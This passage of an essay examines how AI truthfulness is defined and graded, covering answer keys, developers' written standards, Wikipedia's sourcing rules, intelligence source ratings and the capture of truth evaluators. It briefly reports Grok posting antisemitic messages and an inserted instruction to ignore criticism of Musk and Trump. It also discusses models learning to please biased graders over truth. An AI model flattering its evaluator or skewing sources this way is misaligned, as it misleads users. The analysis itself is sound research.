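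A developer could use the rule when writing an answer key for a disputed question. She would ask a panel of specialists for their own answers and their predictions of how others will answer. If the most popular answer differs from the surprisingly popular one, which is the answer that gets more votes than predicted, she would leave the question out of the key or investigate it further. This would be safer than adopting the minority answer, because the proof assumes that people's votes reflect evidence and that they understand how others will vote. If 3% of people say that the Moon landings were fake and the average prediction is 2%, the rule would select "fake", although the extra believers had no extra evidence.

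People can also manipulate the result by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers. Scoring would be less effective for a question such as the origin of COVID-19, where some respondents have political reasons to care more about the result than their score.

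The rule also works only if somebody on the panel has the missing evidence. In 1950, if 10% of the specialists had counted 46 chromosomes on their best slides and said so, and the panel had expected only 2% to give that answer, the rule would have selected 46. If those specialists had trusted the textbook over their own slides and answered 48, the rule would have selected 48.

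## Written standards and who applies them

Even a well-made answer key covers only some of the questions people ask, so developers also write general rules for how their models should answer. These rules affect training because human and automated graders use them to judge answers.

### What the standards ask for

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document asks Claude to be honest in the strict sense of sincerely asserting only what it believes. It also asks that Claude's confidence follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Elsewhere it tells Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to.

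This standard prioritizes content over source when they conflict. An official position is still evidence, so a well-calibrated model would usually end up close to it. The difficulty is that the model has to determine for itself when its reasons are good enough. Levy's warning about laypeople who do their own research would apply to any subject on which the model is less reliable than the experts.

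Askell and colleagues also rule out misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would cover a headline that says, without context, that a doctor died after his vaccination. But they allow answers within a framework that is clear from context, so Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. If someone asks what drinking Red Bull gives you, "wings" would still be a bad answer, because nothing in the question limits it to the slogan.

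OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This rule mostly covers how the model describes its own knowledge and actions, and doesn't specify which sources the model should believe.

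The previous year's edition was more specific. For factual questions, OpenAI (2025) asked for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and for emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where views differ, it told the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance depends on who believes a claim, while evidential support depends on how strong the case for it is. In 1984 the bacterial explanation of ulcers had little acceptance but growing support, and this wording doesn't specify how much attention the model should give such a claim.

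OpenAI's example of a factual question was whether the Earth is flat, where the sources and the evidence agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that in many of the new edition's examples, several principles would each lead to the same answer, so the examples don't show what the model should do in a hard case. He considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, so the preference for reliable sources has probably survived in some form.

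xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published some of the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. In July 2025 they told Grok to look for sources representing all sides and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". They also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The instruction about the media is a judgment of sources, and a crude one, since it gives *The New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* the same presumption of bias. It does apply only to subjective viewpoints, so it doesn't tell Grok to reject a newspaper's facts.

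Wikipedia's rule is much older, and its editors apply it to one another. Until 2012 its verifiability policy opened by defining the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". The current wording is gentler but still requires a reliable source to have published a claim before you can add it, even if "you are sure something is true". If Wikipedia had existed in 1950, an editor who had counted 46 human chromosomes on her own slides would have had to leave the published figure of 48 in the article.

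Wikipedia has good reason to rely on citations, because its editors are mostly anonymous volunteers who cannot check one another's expertise or repeat one another's experiments, but can all look up a source. The policy also leaves some room for judging content. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources, which is roughly what Bayes' rule implies for a claim with a low prior. Editors can also agree to leave out a sourced claim, so they don't have to include a well-sourced falsehood.

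| Standard | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| *Claude's Constitution* (2026) | The model's own belief, which should follow the evidence. Sources count as evidence. |
| Model Spec (October 2025) | Both source and content, with no clear rule for conflicts |
| Model Spec (October 2026), honesty value | What the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| xAI's instructions (July 2025) | The source, through a presumption against media opinion, and support for the claim |
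| Wikipedia's verifiability policy | The source, with stricter requirements for surprising claims |

*SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between what developers promise in their written standards and what their models do. Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of a phrase such as "reliable sources" depends on how the grader interprets it, and the grader is often another of the developer's models.

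### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues' standard against negligent falsehoods is the most careful attempt to define when a false statement is a fault. They reject the obvious rule, a ban on false statements, for two reasons.

The people who enforce a rule against false statements don't always know which statements are false. They can penalise only what they suspect, so the rule has to cover statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable risk depends on the subject and on how confidently the system spoke. A statement with a 60% chance of being true could break the rule if the system presented it as certain.

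The other reason is that the system doesn't always know what is true either. Penalising a false statement would be unfair if all the available information pointed to it being true. So the evaluator also has to ask whether the system could feasibly have recognised the error, given the information it had, how well current AI understands the subject, and the standard of evidence expected in that field. The evaluator doesn't need to consider why the system made the statement.

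Evans and colleagues consider sources when they ask what information the system had. They say that a statement based on an outside source is not negligent if there were good reasons to believe the source. If there were none, relying on it was negligent, and the blame goes to the developer or to whoever gave the system its instructions. A developer who feeds misleading information to its own system can't use that source as an excuse.

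Suppose three models had answered the chromosome question in 1950, and evaluators judged the answers then and again in 1960:

| Answer given in 1950 | Judged in 1950 | Judged in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans have 48 chromosomes", based on textbooks | Acceptable | False but not negligent |
| "Humans have 46 chromosomes", with no evidence | Negligent, because it was probably false | True |
| "Textbooks give 48, but Painter's best cells showed 46" | Acceptable | Acceptable |

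Under this standard, as under Lackey's reasonable-belief rule, evaluators in 1950 would excuse a well-sourced false answer and penalise a correct one without support. By 1960 they would know that 46 is right, so they would accept the lucky guess, as they would with any answer key written after a correction.

The excuse for giving the textbook answer also gets weaker as models get better at checking claims for themselves. A model that could count chromosomes in published photographs could have discovered the mistake, so repeating 48 might be negligent. As models improve in this way, the standard depends less on the reliability of the source and more on the truth of the content.

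On questions that evaluators can't settle, such as how the minimum wage affects employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence and let cautious statements pass. They would even allow a system to say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees. This lets a model challenge a mistaken consensus. But a system known for its expertise can also mislead people by expressing doubt. If it says that most doctors think a vaccine is safe but that it has no idea itself, many listeners will reasonably infer that the doctors' case is weak.

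### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long had to report claims that they could not check. British naval intelligence developed a rating system around the time of the Second World War, now called the Admiralty Code, and NATO forces still use versions of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
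|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The analyst is supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. A trusted agent who reports something absurd might get B5, and a known liar whose story fits everything else might get E2. Someone who received only an overall score of "medium" for each report could not tell these cases apart. The B5 report might be worth a second question to the agent, while the E2 report needs a better source.

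In practice, analysts have trouble separating the two ratings. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from a US Army exercise and found that the great majority of ratings paired A with 1, B with 2 and so on. Good sources do tend to supply true information, so this pattern doesn't prove that the analysts confused the two. But if the letter nearly always predicts the number, the second rating adds very little information.

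Readers of the ratings also have trouble with them. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked officers how likely rated reports were to be true. Their answers depended more on the number than on the letter. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional analysts, for *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023). The analysts estimated the probability that information was accurate for every combination of letter and number. The further apart the two ratings were, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst's estimates were when a combination was repeated.

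That result is the most relevant to training models. Rating the source and the content separately is useful only when the two ratings differ, which is when the analysts' judgments were least dependable. The samples were small, but the participants were professionals doing a task close to their ordinary work.

The code also has a design flaw. Its content rating partly measures sources, because information gets a 1 when other sources confirm it. If those sources copied the original one, a false claim can get the best possible rating. An analyst in 1950 would probably have given an A1 to the false claim that humans have 48 chromosomes.

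### What a reward with two scores would need

A developer could ask a model for two numbers with each claim. One, r, is the share of the source's claims on that subject that the model expects to be true. The other, p, is its probability that this particular claim is true. A grader could then check one of the source's other claims, chosen at random, and set s to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. It would set y in the same way for the claim itself. The penalty would be

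(r − s)² + (p − y)²

Each term is a Brier score, so the model does best by reporting its real estimate of each.

In March 2020, WHO stated that COVID-19 is not airborne. One model might put WHO's reliability at 95% and the probability of this claim at 40%, while another puts both at 95%. Each model's penalty is the sum of its two squared errors, with the reliability estimate scored against another WHO claim. If that other claim turns out true and the COVID-19 claim false, the first model's penalty is 0.0025 + 0.16, or about 0.16, and the second's is 0.0025 + 0.9025, or about 0.91. Both models learn that WHO is usually right, and the second also learns that this doesn't make every WHO statement 95% likely.

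For this to work, the grader would need a stock of checked claims for each source and subject, which hardly anyone has collected on a large scale. It must also be able to leave either term unscored, as the Admiralty Code does with F and 6. While the origin of COVID-19 is unsettled, for example, the grader could score a model's estimate of a source's reliability on related questions and leave the origin itself unscored.

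The model must also avoid using the same evidence twice, which the listener in Olsson's model did. Estimating r only from the source's record on other claims would be safer.

Finally, developers should report results separately for claims where a reliable source is wrong or an unreliable one is right. Good sources are usually right, so a model that copies r into p, much as the analysts paired B with 2, will do well on average. That average would hide the failure the second score was meant to reveal.

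### Who evaluates the evaluators

All of these standards require someone to judge which sources are reliable or which claims are true, and whoever makes that judgment has power over what models tell people. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture truth evaluators and use them for propaganda or censorship. Even a well-meaning official arbiter could entrench today's beliefs by treating its old verdicts as settled.

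Evans and colleagues suggest several protections. Evaluators should concentrate on egregious falsehoods and not try to make AI systems agree with one another. They should mark many of their judgments as provisional and keep reviewing them. Systems should be free to propose unorthodox views with suitable caution. Evans and colleagues also suggest looking at decentralised institutions such as Wikipedia and prediction markets, which may be harder to capture because no small group runs them.

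Critics have replied that this is too optimistic. Wikipedia and academia are both decentralised, and many people complain that both lean to the left. Prediction markets and open-source software have better reputations, but they deal with questions that are settled fairly soon, such as who wins an election or whether a program crashes. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on what causes differences in income between two groups. If the critics are right, decentralisation has been shown to work mainly on questions where capture was already difficult.

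One answer is that capture is a matter of degree. We could estimate how often political bias leads an evaluator to a wrong verdict, and prefer evaluators for whom it rarely does. Most questions people ask, about chemistry or software or whether a certain doctor has the right specialism, hardly depend on politics. Users can also ask a model whether a topic is controversial and what the other side's best argument is.

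Critics reply that if biased verdicts reward a model for false answers on even a few political questions, the model may learn to please the evaluator rather than tell the truth, and could do the same on other subjects. This is the human simulator problem again, with a politician in place of the person watching the vault. Anthropic's experience gives the worry some support, since Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. But a model could also learn a narrow exception, such as using certain phrases on certain topics. Which happens probably depends on how many of the verdicts are biased and how easily the model can recognise them.

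Critics have also pointed out that certification could make a captured evaluator more harmful. People soon learn to distrust a chatbot that often misleads them, but they may keep trusting it if a respected body has certified it as truthful, including on subjects where the certifier is biased.

### The American order on "truth-seeking" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful about factual matters, to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the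 user asks for them or can readily see them.

As written, the truth-seeking principle resembles the companies' own standards. It is mainly about content and mentions reliable information only in connection with uncertainty. A model that said the origin of COVID-19 was disputed would seem to comply, although the White House itself presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

The neutrality principle is harder to apply neutrally because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it forbids, with no example from the other side. The order also criticizes a model for refusing to accept misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Whether that would be acceptable is a moral question, which no answer key could settle by observation. OpenAI includes almost the same question in its October 2025 spec and accepts a plain "yes", so the government and the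 company wanted the same answer in this case at least.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, issued follow-up guidance in December 2025. It requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to obtain vendor documents such as model cards (summaries of how a model was made and tested) and rules for acceptable use. It also requires a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance contains no official list of true answers or approved sources.

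This makes direct capture less likely, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the officials who read the complaints. A company that could lose a contract over an answer has reason to guess what those officials believe and train its model accordingly. Neither the order nor the guidance would show this change. Companies face similar pressure from other governments and from their own owners.

### How visible each kind of capture is

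Someone who wanted to control a model's answers could change either the list of trusted sources or the answer key. The list is shorter and easier to read than the key. Wikipedia publishes its verdicts on often-discussed sources, with links to the arguments behind them, and anyone can see when a verdict changed. When its editors decided in 2017 that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable, newspapers around the world reported it.

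In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction was a single readable sentence, so people didn't need expertise to see what was wrong with it.

A list can also stay the same while a source on it changes. For years the CDC's website said that vaccines do not cause autism, which many large studies support. In November 2025, under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, the agency changed the page to say that this "is not an evidence-based claim". A support reward that relied on the CDC would have begun to reward a different answer the next time the developer saved a new copy of the page, while an answer key written earlier would have kept the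 old answer. Reporters noticed this change at once, but they would be less likely to notice one on an obscure page.

Answer keys are harder to inspect. Developers often keep them secret so that models can't memorise them, and they may contain many answers. Suppose a key has 100,000 answers, and someone alters 200 of them, all on one political subject. An auditor who checks 500 answers at random has a 37% chance of finding none of the altered ones. A model trained on the key could lose only about 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, which nobody would notice. If the subject has 1,000 questions and the auditor samples only those, checking 20 answers gives her a 99% chance of finding at least one altered answer.

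| | List of sources | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one change | Alters the treatment of every claim from that source | Alters one answer |
| How outsiders can check it | Read the list and compare it with earlier versions | Test the answers on sensitive subjects, if they can see them |
| What they are likely to miss | A trusted source that changes what it publishes | A few altered answers among many correct ones |

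An unfair verdict on a newspaper is easier to defend than an altered answer. An auditor who finds an altered answer can often show that it is false, but every newspaper has made mistakes that somebody can quote to support an unfair verdict.

These comparisons assume that the list exists and outsiders can read it. A support reward that relies on a search engine has no list to inspect, and the sources it uses can change whenever the engine changes its ranking. Developers can also promise not to interfere. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But outsiders would have trouble checking that promise without seeing the instructions, and it doesn't cover the choice of training data.

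### Grokipedia's sources

In June 2025 Musk said that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct its errors and train on the result. That October the company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk presents as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he calls biased. Grokipedia can serve as a test of how quickly outsiders can detect a change in sources.

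Triedman and Mantzarlis needed only weeks to compare nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia's text derived closely from Wikipedia's, but the citations were very different. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that Grokipedia's articles are typically longer but have fewer references per word.

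Someone who thinks Wikipedia's editors are biased will not accept their list as a measure of source quality. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answer this objection by also using ratings from outside researchers, and they again find more low-quality sources in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Those ratings could share some of Wikipedia's biases, though even someone who puts little trust in either set of ratings has reason to doubt Stormfront. An article can also cite a low-quality source for a legitimate purpose, such as documenting what the source says.

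Grokipedia's articles about elected officials and controversial topics resembled their Wikipedia versions less than its other articles did. A reader who sampled Grokipedia at random would therefore have underestimated how much it differed on politics, the same mistake the auditor of the altered answer key would have made.

Neither comparison measured how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. A program can count citations across hundreds of thousands of articles, but checking the statements would require independent evidence for each one. Other AI systems have begun to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 *The Guardian* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answering a little over a dozen questions. A support reward that accepted Grokipedia as a source would reinforce those answers whether or not anyone had checked the statements they relied on.
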